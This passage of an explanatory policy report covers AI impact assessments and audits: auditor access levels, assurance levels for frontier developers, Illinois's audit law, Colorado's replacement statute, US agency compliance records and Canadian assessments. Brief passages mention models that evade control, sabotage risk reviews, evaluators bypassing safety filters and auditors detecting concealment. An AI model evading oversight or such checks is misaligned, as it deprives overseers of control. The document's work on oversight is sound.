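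p_A p_B + ρ √(p_A(1 − p_A) p_B(1 − p_B)).

Suppose two systems that check for faults each miss 10% of them. If their misses are unrelated, both overlook the same 10 faults in every 1,000. With a correlation of 0.5 the number rises to 55, and with perfect correlation it is 100, so the second system adds nothing. Rules on ownership and fees don't address this correlation.

### What each level of access can establish

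*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) distinguishes black-box access (the auditor can only query a system), white-box access (the auditor can also inspect the model's internals) and outside-the-box access (the auditor sees code, data and documents). Other researchers add a grey-box level for partial access to the internals. For the hiring tool, the differences might look like this:

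| Access | What the auditor can use | What the auditor might establish | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Test applications and the resulting scores | Women score lower than equally qualified men | Why, and whether all customers have this version |
| Grey-box | Some internal signals, such as the probabilities behind an output | A more precise estimate of the gap from the same number of tests | The cause of the gap |
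| White-box | Everything inside the model, with the ability to retrain it | Which features of an application produce the gap, and whether retraining removes it | Whether the vendor knew |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, internal tests, records and interviews with staff | The vendor saw the gap before launch, and a named manager approved the release | Anything the vendor left out of its files |

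Black-box tests can prove that a fault exists, but they can't reliably rule one out. If a system fails once in 10,000 queries, an auditor who runs 1,000 random queries has about a 90% chance of seeing no failure. In a day of five million queries, the same system would fail about 500 times. Developers often limit how many queries an evaluator can send, which makes rare faults even harder to find. Some also update the model during testing, so the earlier results no longer apply.

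*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) considers information and time separately from access to the model. Evaluators who know how the company ran its own tests can look for gaps in them, and with several weeks they can design new tests and repeat those that gave odd results. Two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5.

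The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term. Charnock and colleagues suggest three combinations of access and information. Black-box access with minimal information might be enough for a minor update. Grey-box access with substantial information would suit a model significantly more capable than the last. They would reserve white-box access with comprehensive information mainly for the largest advances and for cases where the launch decision depends on the result.

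Even an auditor with full access can miss some of a system's behaviour. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that outside researchers and users often observe behaviour that may not emerge in controlled tests, so an auditor of the hiring tool should also talk to recruiters and read applicants' complaints.

### Why audit the company as well as the model

The proposal by Brundage and colleagues applies to developers of frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. The paper has nearly 50 authors, several of whom work for organisations that evaluate AI systems and could gain from a larger market for audits. Not all the authors endorse every claim, according to the paper.

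They warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor is right about the part examined and wrong about the company. They describe four kinds, which can also occur with ordinary high-impact systems:

- The company shows the auditor its best system. The hiring vendor might submit its newest version while most employers still use an older one.
- Settings change after the audit. An employer that raises the cut-off from 60 to 80 gets a much larger gap between men and women from the same software.
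- Safe parts form an unsafe whole, as with the surgical risk system and the ward alarms in the hospital example.
- The company protects one entrance and neglects another. It might secure its public website but store the model where a thief could copy it and run it without safeguards.

The auditor should study three things together: the models and the software around them, the computing hardware and what the company uses it for, and how managers make decisions. Hardware records could reveal a model that the company never mentioned, and interviews can reveal that staff routinely skip a rule that seems sound as written.

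These audits would not replace checks on the organisations that use AI. If the hiring tool runs on a frontier model, an audit of that model can't show whether an employer's cut-off is fair. But Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of the vendor is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Readers also need to know how far they can rely on an audit. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

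| Level | Duration | Access | What the auditor can detect | What the auditor still assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of one system, some internal documents, key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, and glaring gaps in documentation | Most of what the company says is true |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems, safety documents, decision records, staff from several departments | Negligence and selective reporting of test results | The samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor |
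| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine any decision | Most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs | The monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several independently chosen teams, tamper-evident records, hardware checks, short-notice inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Nobody has found a completely new way to evade the checks |

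At AAL-1, an auditor might report that three weeks of tests produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2, the auditor could add that it had repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that managers followed the release rules. A reader who sees only the word "audited" would not know which level of audit was done.

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that AAL-1 costs $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 costs $1 million or more, and higher levels cost several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. AAL-1 audits already exist, and Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only if significant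 investment began soon.

### What Illinois requires

Illinois will require the largest frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026, according to Northern Public Radio's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies the audit duty to companies that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

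The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act's rules on managing and reporting catastrophic risk. These rules require the developer to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how it identifies dangerous capabilities, reduces the risks, secures unreleased models and handles models it uses only internally. The auditor also assesses the company's internal controls.

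A risk is "catastrophic" if a model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by an AI without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. This definition would not cover harm from a model that ranked a million women too low for jobs.

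The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience working with experts in frontier model safety, but the Act does not create a body to accredit auditors.

The auditor gets all materials it reasonably needs, including the unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may require the auditor to read them on site and may restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state also receives the redacted copy, so its officials may be unable to judge whether the developer removed too much. Failing to have an audit can cost the developer up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

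The law doesn't specify an assurance level, so one auditor might spend a few weeks reading documents while another tests models for months. It also leaves developers to define their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, so a developer with a lax threshold could pass the audit. But the auditor has to explain material deviations and sign the report, and a developer that ignores its own framework now risks having an outsider find out.

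Illinois's frontier AI law requires independent third-party audits, unlike similar laws in New York and California (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this requirement as a move away from self-reported compliance and compares it to the audits of online platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act. DLA Piper (2026) calls the Illinois law the only US AI law with a third-party audit requirement, but New York City's bias-audit law for hiring tools also has one.

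The three states also differ in how they protect employees who report problems. These employees could tell an auditor what is missing from the files. Illinois requires large developers to have an anonymous reporting process with monthly updates, while New York's law has no whistleblower provisions. In California, covered employees can sue over retaliation, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

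Federal law could eventually govern these audits. The Illinois Act lets developers comply through a designated federal law if that law requires equivalent audits. DLA Piper reports that two members of Congress, one from each party, have published a draft under which the federal government would license and oversee auditors.

### Too few auditors and unsettled criteria

*Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Bramwell, 2026), a newspaper column, objects that the law describes a profession that does not exist. This is partly true. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised organisations have only a few hundred full-time employees working on frontier AI. METR has about 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research 15 to 20.

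The shortage may be manageable in Illinois, because few companies are likely to meet both thresholds. Audits of ordinary high-impact systems require fewer rare skills and can cost far less (Deloitte charged Amsterdam €35,000), but there are many more systems to audit.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor could hire specialists from several firms, and that an accreditation programme could train academics. They also point to product testing, where demand created a large industry. The mark of one testing organisation, UL, appears on 22 billion products a year. But that industry took many decades to grow, and MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* puts the time before the Illinois audits begin at roughly a year and a half. Companies that must have an audit by a deadline may accept a poor one, and strict rules on shareholdings would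 exclude many of the people who know the technology best.

Auditors also lack settled criteria. The Illinois Act directs them to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which has an established meaning in accounting but not in AI. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine national governments and the European Union, published guidance for outside evaluators, the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). According to UK AISI, the British member, it is the network's first. Better measurement will make results easier to compare, but someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

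The proposed remedy is a body like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects US financial auditors. It would set standards, repeat some audits and punish bad ones. Brundage and colleagues suggest judging audit quality partly by whether auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. But the accounting board's inspectors have repeatedly found auditors following checklists mechanically and neglecting details, so supervision reduces the problem without ending it. An AI version would also need legislation to give it real powers.

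### Secrets and paying clients

Companies have good reasons to worry about leaks. An evaluator with access to safety filters could learn to bypass them, and someone who sees a model's output probabilities may be able to work out parts of its design. Auditors with several clients could accidentally carry knowledge from one to another. The Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, supports outside assessments "where appropriate" in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), a wording that leaves developers plenty of discretion.

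Other industries handle similar secrets with confidentiality agreements, monitored computers and on-site reading rooms. Developers can also let auditors study a model's internals through a controlled interface without giving them a copy. Secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a computer, could keep the developer's model and the auditor's test questions hidden from each other. Anthropic and the UK institute have tried this, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. The simpler safeguards work today, but an auditor who can't take notes will find it harder to document the evidence, and another auditor will find it harder to check the work.

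Auditors' dependence on their clients is the most serious weakness, because it can undermine an otherwise well-designed audit. Illinois bans fees that depend on the result, but an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. Other professions have treated a firm's independence as threatened when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. A firm that charges $1 million for an audit would need yearly revenue of at least $10 million to stay within 10%, which is a lot for an organisation with 20 employees. Brundage and colleagues concede that frontier auditors may need a higher limit.

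Brundage and colleagues would prefer that audit funding come from a source other than the audited company, such as insurers, an industry levy or a regulator-run fund. Insurers want accurate estimates of risk because they pay for the losses, but some are excluding AI from their policies, and they have little reason to care about harms for which nobody can claim. A levy would require the industry's agreement or a law. There is little evidence yet on how well these arrangements work, and Brundage and colleagues do not choose among them.

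If a regulator collected the levy and assigned auditors from an accredited list, the company would control neither the choice of auditor nor the fee. The regulator might choose badly or for political reasons, so it would have to publish its criteria. That risk still seems smaller than the risk of letting the audited company choose its own auditor.

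## The case against mandatory assessments

Illinois has mandated outside audits of AI developers before anyone has settled what the auditors should measure. Critics of mandatory assessments see this as typical, but they want nearly opposite remedies. Some consider assessments expensive guesswork and want the law to act on actual decisions and proven harm instead. Others fear that a completed form or a favourable audit will make a system seem acceptable when the government should restrict or ban it.

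### The burden of assessing

Much of the cost of an assessment is fixed. A company that sells tenant-screening software to ten landlords must document and test its model much as a company with a thousand customers does, but with far less revenue to pay for the work.

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it estimated that a provider would spend €6,000 to €7,000 on meeting the requirements for an average high-risk system costing about €170,000, and €3,000 to €7,500 on verifying compliance, which is about 5% to 9% of the system's price in total. Users would spend another €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight. A company without a quality management system would also have to build one, which a study for the Commission estimated would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year for maintenance. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the proposal,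 warned in 2021 that a small business could face costs of up to €400,000. That is almost exactly the study's upper estimate for building a quality management system and maintaining it for a year, so it applies to a company that doesn't already have one.

All these figures are forecasts for a draft that legislators later changed, and nobody can compare them with actual costs yet because the EU has postponed the high-risk duties. When the Commission proposed the 2026 amendments in November 2025, it expected that extending concessions for small firms, such as simpler technical documentation, to somewhat larger ones would save companies at least €225 million a year. That estimate excludes any harm that simpler documentation might fail to prevent.

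Delay can also do harm. Suppose the first hospital's 4,000 urgent patients were a year's worth, and the assessment of its triage tool took three months. In that time, nurses working alone would have rated 16 more patients too low than nurses using the tool. But the assessment also revealed the tool's errors with interpreted descriptions. Without it, the hospital would have used the tool for everyone, causing 24 extra errors every year. If the tool had had no such fault, the delay would have added the 16 errors without preventing any, and the hospital couldn't have known this beforehand.

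Vague terms add to the burden, because a company that can't tell whether a law covers it has to pay for advice or avoid the technology. Critics would rather rely on existing laws that forbid discrimination, whatever tool a landlord uses. They would also give rejected applicants an explanation and a way to correct mistakes. Colorado has moved a long way toward this approach.

### How Colorado dropped its assessments

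Colorado's AI Act of 2024 applied to AI that was a "substantial factor" in decisions about jobs, housing, loans, healthcare and similar matters. Developers and deployers had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Deployers also had to have a risk-management programme and complete an impact assessment every year and within 90 days of a substantial modification. The assessment covered the system's purpose, its data and performance, the risks of discrimination, and how the deployer addressed them. Deployers with fewer than 50 employees were exempt from the programme and the assessment under certain conditions, which partly addressed the small-business objection.

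Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado AI Act in May 2024 but warned of a "complex compliance regime", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Attempts to amend it in the 2025 session failed, and a special session in August 2025 only delayed its start from February to 30 June 2026. Also in August 2025, the state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, who would have to enforce the Act, called it "really problematic".

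That quotation comes from the complaint that xAI (2026), Elon Musk's AI company, filed against the state on 9 April 2026. xAI argued that the rules on discrimination would force developers to change their models' outputs to suit the state's preferred viewpoints. The US Justice Department intervened two weeks later. This was the federal government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law under a presidential order of December 2025, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026). On 27 April, after xAI and the state jointly asked for a pause, a magistrate judge temporarily barred Weiser from enforcing the Act.

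A state working group had meanwhile proposed a narrower law. Legislators introduced Senate Bill 26-189 on 1 May (Proskauer, *Major Developments Put Colorado’s AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation*, 2026), and Polis signed it on 14 May. Its sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, had also sponsored the 2024 Act, which he now called "pretty aggressive" (CBS News, *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026). The 2024 Act never took effect, so its repeal shows that opposition was strong but not what the assessments would have cost or found.

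The new law applies to decisions from 1 January 2027, but enforcement may start later. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that the judge's pause also covers any replacement passed in the same session. The state can't punish violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI must file that request within 28 days of "final adoption of rulemaking" for the old Act or its replacement (U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine took this to mean June 2026 at the latest, whereas Baker McKenzie (2026) thought the case was on hold until the attorney general adopts rules for the new law. If Baker McKenzie is right and the order still stands in January, the new law will apply for some time before the state can punish violations of it. The lawsuit may also become moot, since legislators removed many of the provisions that xAI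 attacked.

### What replaced them

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers technology that materially influences decisions about education, jobs, housing, finance, insurance, healthcare, and essential government services. A deployer must tell people beforehand that it uses such technology, though a prominent public notice is enough. If someone gets a bad result, the deployer must explain the decision and the technology's role in plain language within 30 days. The person can ask to correct inaccurate personal data and to have a human reconsider the decision. The reviewer must have training and the power to overturn the decision, and must look at the primary evidence rather than simply defer to the system. But deployers must offer this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

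Developers must tell deployers about a system's known limitations and any material updates, which would help when a supplier's update invalidates an earlier audit. The law is broader than the old one in some respects. It drops the exemptions for banks and credit unions (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026) and applies to organisations of any size (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026). It would cover the hiring tool from the earlier example. However, it excludes fraud prevention and most uses by healthcare providers, so it would probably not cover the benefits agency's fraud model or the hospital's triage tool.

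The words "materially influence" largely determine which uses count. An output must be more than a "de minimis" (negligible) factor in the decision, and it must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses don't count.

The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), published in August, offered two readings of "de minimis". Under Standard 1, only a trifling, trivial or incidental factor is negligible. Under Standard 2, any factor that is not "substantial" is negligible, which may include an output if independent information played a significantly larger role. Both standards presume material influence if the output concerns the applicant, the decision-maker saw it, and the decision agrees with it.

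Suppose a letting agent sees an applicant's low score, reads her payslips and bank statements, and rejects her. The presumption applies, but the agent could rebut it. Under Standard 1, he could do so with, for example, a judgement he recorded before seeing the score. Under Standard 2, he could do so by showing that he analysed the payslips and statements independently, that they supported the rejection, and that he had the knowledge and authority to decide. If he succeeds, the applicant has no right under this law to an explanation or a review.

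Crenshaw (2026) says in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the department chose Standard 2 in its interim draft of 6 October. Goodwin had expected the new statute to cover more systems than the old "substantial factor" test did. Standard 2 brings that test back through the definition of "de minimis".

CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, argued that the broad terms could discourage innovation and pointed to California's narrower "substantially replace" test. Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, objected that the presumption "conflates correlation with causation", because an agent may agree with a score for separate reasons. His logic is right, but the agent can rebut the presumption with their own records, while the applicant has no records to prove that the agent relied on the score.

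Crenshaw also wanted at least 12 months between the final rules and the first obligations, and complained that the department had published no quantitative analysis of compliance costs. So the department writing the rules has provided no cost estimate even for Colorado's lighter approach. After a hearing on 26 October, Weiser has until 1 January to adopt the final version.

### What a rejected tenant can find out

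Suppose a tenant-screening tool rejects a woman's rental application because her file contains the eviction record of someone with the same name. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) requires landlords to give specific reasons, not just cite internal policy. If the reason was a risk score, they must disclose the score and the data behind it. The woman can then spot the mistake, have it corrected and ask for a review. An impact assessment would probably have missed the mistake, because one bad file hardly changes an error rate. But the explanation may arrive 30 days after the rejection, when the flat may already have another tenant.

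Suppose the tool scores 5,000 applicants who would all have paid their rent on time. 4,000 pay with their own money, and the tool rejects 160 of them (4%). The other 1,000 use housing vouchers, and it rejects 120 of them (12%) because it gives their credit history the same weight even though the voucher covers most of the rent. Each rejected voucher holder could receive a letter with an accurate explanation that mentions a low credit score. There would be no false data to correct, and the law doesn't require anyone to correct a score. Nobody could tell from a single letter that the tool rejected voucher holders at three times the rate of other applicants.

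If a quarter of the 280 wrongly rejected applicants asked for a review and half of those succeeded, 35 would get a new decision, leaving 245 without one. An assessment that compared the two groups could lead the vendor to give credit history less weight for voucher holders. If their rejection rate fell to 4%, the tool would wrongly reject 200 people instead of 280. With the same rates of review and success, 25 of them would get a new decision, leaving 175 without one.

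| Approach | Wrong rejections that remain |
|---|---|
| Neither | 280 |
| Individual reviews only | 245 |
| Group comparison and repair only | 200 |
| Both | 175 |

The shares of rejected applicants who seek and win a review are invented, and the individual approach would do better if enough reviews succeeded. Assessors would also need a way to learn which rejected applicants would have paid their rent, such as later records from other landlords. But the two methods find different faults, so neither can replace the other.

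Senate President James Coleman, a sponsor of the new law, recalled applying for a job as Rashad and hearing nothing. Two weeks later he applied again as James and got the job. He could compare two results, which an applicant with a single rejection cannot do.

In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), the US privacy group EPIC criticises the removal of the duty of care, the risk programmes and the impact assessments. EPIC also objects that many industries are exempt and that people can't sue under the new law, which only the attorney general can enforce. Until 2030, he generally has to give companies 60 days to correct a violation if he thinks it can be corrected. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for his department in the first fiscal year, enough for two-fifths of a full-time post. EPIC and two other groups asked him to bring back risk assessments through the rules.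 In October, EPIC testified that many of the draft rules would still let deployers avoid responsibility.

According to the Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the sponsors reply that people who lose a home or a job to automated technology deserve to know the criteria and to have mistakes corrected, and that the law achieves this without being onerous for businesses. Goodwin adds that companies may keep testing anyway. In discrimination cases, courts divide the blame between developer and deployer according to fault, and neither can use a contract to pass on liability for its own conduct. A record of careful tests would therefore be useful in court.

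This is plausible for large companies that expect lawsuits. It is less convincing for a landlord whose applicants don't know that a group-wide gap exists, because a claimant needs some evidence to start a case and the law no longer requires anyone to produce it. A company may also prefer not to run a test whose result could be used against it.

### When paperwork protects a bad system

The other objection is that a finished assessment can protect the organisation that wrote it. Under Colorado's 2024 Act, a landlord could have used its risk-management programme to show reasonable care, even if the tool wrongly rejected 12% of voucher holders. Those applicants would then have faced a landlord with documented evidence of its diligence. Goodman and Trehu (2022) warn in *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* that inadequate audits can mask harmful practices by giving false assurance. Weak compliance,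 which the next section examines, makes this worse, but even an honest assessment can have the same effect if readers mistake it for approval.

Assessments also tend to shift attention from whether to use a system to how to use it. Before the Smart Check pilot, Amsterdam had favourable paperwork on the system, but its Participation Council wanted the project stopped. By then the city had spent years fixing the system, which gives any organisation a reason to try it.

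Some critics would ban certain uses of AI regardless of test results. The EU bans AI that infers the emotions of workers or students, except for medical or safety reasons. In most other settings, emotion recognition counts as high-risk, and a provider may sell it after a conformity assessment. A critic who doubts that faces reliably reveal feelings, or who considers the practice intrusive even when it works, would see the CE marking on such a product as an official endorsement of a mistake, whether or not its error rates were equal for men and women.

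Defenders of mandatory assessments can reply that an assessment may also end in a refusal, as Amsterdam's evaluation of the pilot did. Bans suit uses that are wrong nearly everywhere, but a legislature can't ban one landlord's badly weighted credit score without first learning about it. Without a mandatory assessment, the landlord could keep using the same tool, and anyone who wanted to challenge it would have less evidence.

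The argument that assessments give false assurance is strongest against laws that reward an organisation for completing the paperwork. Colorado's new law avoids this by stating that complying with it is no defence to a breach of any other law. Legislators could include the same clause in a law that requires assessments, and let a regulator stop a system even when its assessment is complete.

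## Do self-completed assessments find harms and change decisions?

When staff complete an assessment of their own organisation's system, they may identify a harm, and the organisation may then change or stop the system. Outsiders can count completed assessments fairly easily, but they seldom learn which harms staff identified. When a system does change, outsiders often can't tell whether the assessment was the reason.

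DWP and Amsterdam both found disparities in their own models, but they did so by calculating rates for different groups on real cases, not by filling in a form. Two well-documented cases also can't show how often self-assessment works. US federal agencies provide a broader test because they had to apply the same safeguards to hundreds of systems by the same date.

### The US deadline of 3 April 2026

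M-25-21 gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to put the minimum practices in place for high-impact systems or stop using those systems. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), by the Washington think tank Brookings, reports that before the deadline, 41 agencies listed more than 3,600 uses of AI in their inventories for 2025 and classed 445 as high-impact. More than 85% of the high-impact uses already deployed lacked some of the required information about risk measures. Agencies write these inventories themselves and may have done work they didn't record, so the figure doesn't show how many systems lacked safeguards.

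For FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, reporters asked 28 agencies in April what they had done to comply, and read the updated inventories. The replies and the inventories did not always match:

| Agency | Reply to FedScoop | Updated inventory |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs (VA) | It had complied | All nine compliance fields filled in for 90 deployed high-impact uses; four others moved back to pre-deployment or retired |
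| NASA | Its one high-impact use had proper guardrails | Monitoring still in development, independent review unfinished |
| Labor | It had paused or discontinued anything that fell short | One high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information |
| State | It had decommissioned nothing | One high-impact pilot retired; no information on appeals for the other two high-impact uses |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | It was still confirming the status of its systems | A records system reclassified as not high-impact; the one deployed high-impact use not yet compliant |
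| Energy | None | Both deployed high-impact uses reclassified as not high-impact |
| General Services Administration | It had not had to stop anything | No risk levels |
| Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security | None | Not published |

VA has the best record in this table. It filled in nine fields for each of its 90 systems, which include tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast examinations. But completed fields don't show whether the underlying tests were any good, or whether they led staff to find and fix a fault. Four of the 94 uses involved left deployment. VA may have withdrawn them because an assessment found a problem or because the paperwork was not ready, and FedScoop doesn't give the reason.

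The reclassifications are also ambiguous. The Department of Energy's two systems were Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365, general office assistants at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. An assistant that drafts emails is rarely a principal basis for a decision about anybody, so the "high-impact" label was quite possibly wrong from the start. The same may be true of the EPA's records system. Still, both agencies changed the labels in the month when "high-impact" began to require real work, and changing a label is much easier than arranging an independent review. Unless an agency publishes its reasons, outsiders can't tell whether it was correcting a mistake or avoiding the requirements.

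Agencies had also been downgrading systems before the deadline. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories by agency and name. Of those flagged as affecting rights or safety in 2024, 175 kept an equivalent label and 32 lost it. Eight other uses gained it. The 32 include nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, some of which help triage threats at FBI field offices. For more than half of the downgrades, agencies said the output was not "the principal basis" for a decision. The government had meanwhile narrowed the test from outputs that "significantly influence" a result to outputs that are a principal basis for it. This change accounts for part of the shift, and agencies may have applied the new test correctly.

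Agencies hardly used waivers. FedScoop found one at the Department of Energy, for a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons learned. The department waived the tool's independent review, although it classed the tool as not high-impact and so did not need a waiver. The paperwork that waivers require may be why agencies preferred to change a system's classification or status.

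Lack of time is a weak excuse for the agencies that missed the deadline. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told FedScoop that they had been working on similar practices since March 2024, under the previous administration's rules. Homeland Security, however, could point to a partial government shutdown that had by then lasted more than 50 days.

### What Homeland Security changed by July

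The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which has more than 50 high-impact uses at various stages, published its update in July with most of the risk sections filled in. Either the safeguards had existed since April and the public couldn't see them, or the department had run some systems for months without them.

FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* compares the update with the January version. Customs and Border Protection downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers without giving a reason, and deleted the safeguard information it had entered. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved its licence plate reader, which had been in operation since September 2025, back to the pilot stage, which can exempt it from the minimum practices. ICE also removed the reader's safeguard fields, all of which had read "in-progress".

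Other entries became more informative. DHS said it downgraded a visa database that uses facial recognition to detect fraud because officers use it as an advanced search function and not as a principal basis for decisions, an explanation critics can at least dispute. DHS also upgraded an airport security tool called Answer Engine to high-impact, though it declared an appeals process "not applicable". ICE disclosed that a translation tool for immigration interviews had been running since June 2025, though the January inventory had listed it as not yet deployed.

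ICE also retired two high-impact systems but did not explain why, so it is unclear whether assessments led it to drop them. If they did, that would be strong evidence that the American rules change decisions. Hurricane Score, in use since February 2019, rated from one to five how likely people awaiting immigration proceedings outside detention were to abscond. The other system screened job applicants' résumés and had been in use only since January 2026. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings guessed that Hurricane Score had not helped as intended. ICE dropped the résumé tool while under scrutiny for how it vetted its many new recruits.

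The Coast Guard also retired a high-impact tool that detected people in distress in the water. If the tool worked, removing it could lead to deaths, so the number of retired systems is a poor measure of how much harm an assessment programme prevents.

### What government auditors found afterwards

Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside US government departments, have since checked some of the agencies' accounts. The inspector general for the tax service (IRS) examined how staff had documented data quality for high-impact AI. According to FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026), one of five cases had documents describing the test procedures, and the other four had no testing documentation. Staff said they had done the checks, and managers admitted they had not prioritised documenting or standardising them.

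Five cases are too few to estimate a rate for the whole IRS. *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) reports that the agency has hundreds of AI uses and had not yet assessed the risks of some. The finding from the five cases does support one argument for self-assessment, that good work can happen without good paperwork. However, a reviewer can't examine a test that nobody wrote down, and a new employee can't repeat it after an update. The IRS agreed to complete impact assessments for its deployed high-impact systems by November 2026, seven months after the deadline. It may struggle to do them well. *Artificial Intelligence* (GAO, 2026), a report by the audit office of Congress, found that staff cuts had left the IRS without enough skilled employees to support or develop new AI tools.

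The Small Business Administration (SBA) is a clearer case of misclassification. In April it was among the agencies that had identified no high-impact uses. In September its inspector general described a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic loans, which was missing from the inventory. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that SBA managers said the pilot was not high-impact, although the model could flag loans as fraudulent. The inspector general disagreed. Fraud detection is presumed to be high-impact, so the managers at least owed a written explanation.

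The SBA had no process for identifying high-impact systems, and it agreed to create one. The IRS already lets a senior official overrule a colleague who decides that a listed use is not high-impact, but such a rule can't help with a system that is missing from the inventory. An earlier GAO audit found that the SBA had used a machine-learning tool against loan fraud as early as 2021 but didn't publish its first inventory until spring 2026.

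The Department of Agriculture's (USDA) Office of Inspector General (OIG) concluded that the department had missed the April deadline for the minimum practices, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. FedManager's *USDA AI Oversight Lags as Watchdog Warns of Cybersecurity Gaps* quotes the auditors' warning that governing mainly by self-reporting can create "a false sense of security". The department updated its list of about 84 AI uses once a year. USDA OIG's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026) recommends a risk assessment and an impact analysis before any AI goes on the department's network. The audit was mainly about cybersecurity, so it provides little evidence about harm to the public.

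Even VA's record looks less complete once unassessed software is considered, because an agency can fill in every field for 90 systems and still overlook a risk in a tool that it never put through the process. According to FedScoop, VA's inspector general was concerned that the department's leaders did not acknowledge staff's high-impact uses of AI chat tools, and that risk management was insufficient as a result. Interviews suggested that the leaders had put rapid access to the tools first.

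These audits were good at finding missing systems, missing documents and doubtful labels, but the auditors did not test whether the systems wrongly flagged or refused people. An agency's model may be fair or unfair whatever the state of its files.

### Canada's published assessments

Canadian departments publish their completed questionnaires, so researchers have more to study. Kaye counted 22 published assessments in *How Canada’s Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* (August 2024), more than five years after the directive took effect. The immigration department had written nearly half of them. Two officials who oversee the process told her that quality varied but had improved. IT departments had written many of the early assessments, and the officials thought that teams with lawyers and subject specialists did better. Their opinion is informed, but they are responsible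 for the programme, and nobody independently graded the 22 assessments for her article.

Kaye's best example of a useful assessment concerns a tool that sorts work permit applications from young people. The immigration department published the questionnaire with an analysis of how the tool treated applicants by sex, age and other characteristics. Immigration lawyers had asked for such analyses before, mostly without success. They learned from this one that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affected how the department categorised applicants. Will Tao, one of the lawyers and a critic of the assessment process, called the disclosure "unheard of". It helped him give clients better advice and ask better questions. Kaye does not report that the department changed the tool. The same department's assessment of its visitor visa model was less useful to applicants because it neglected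 the harm of waiting.

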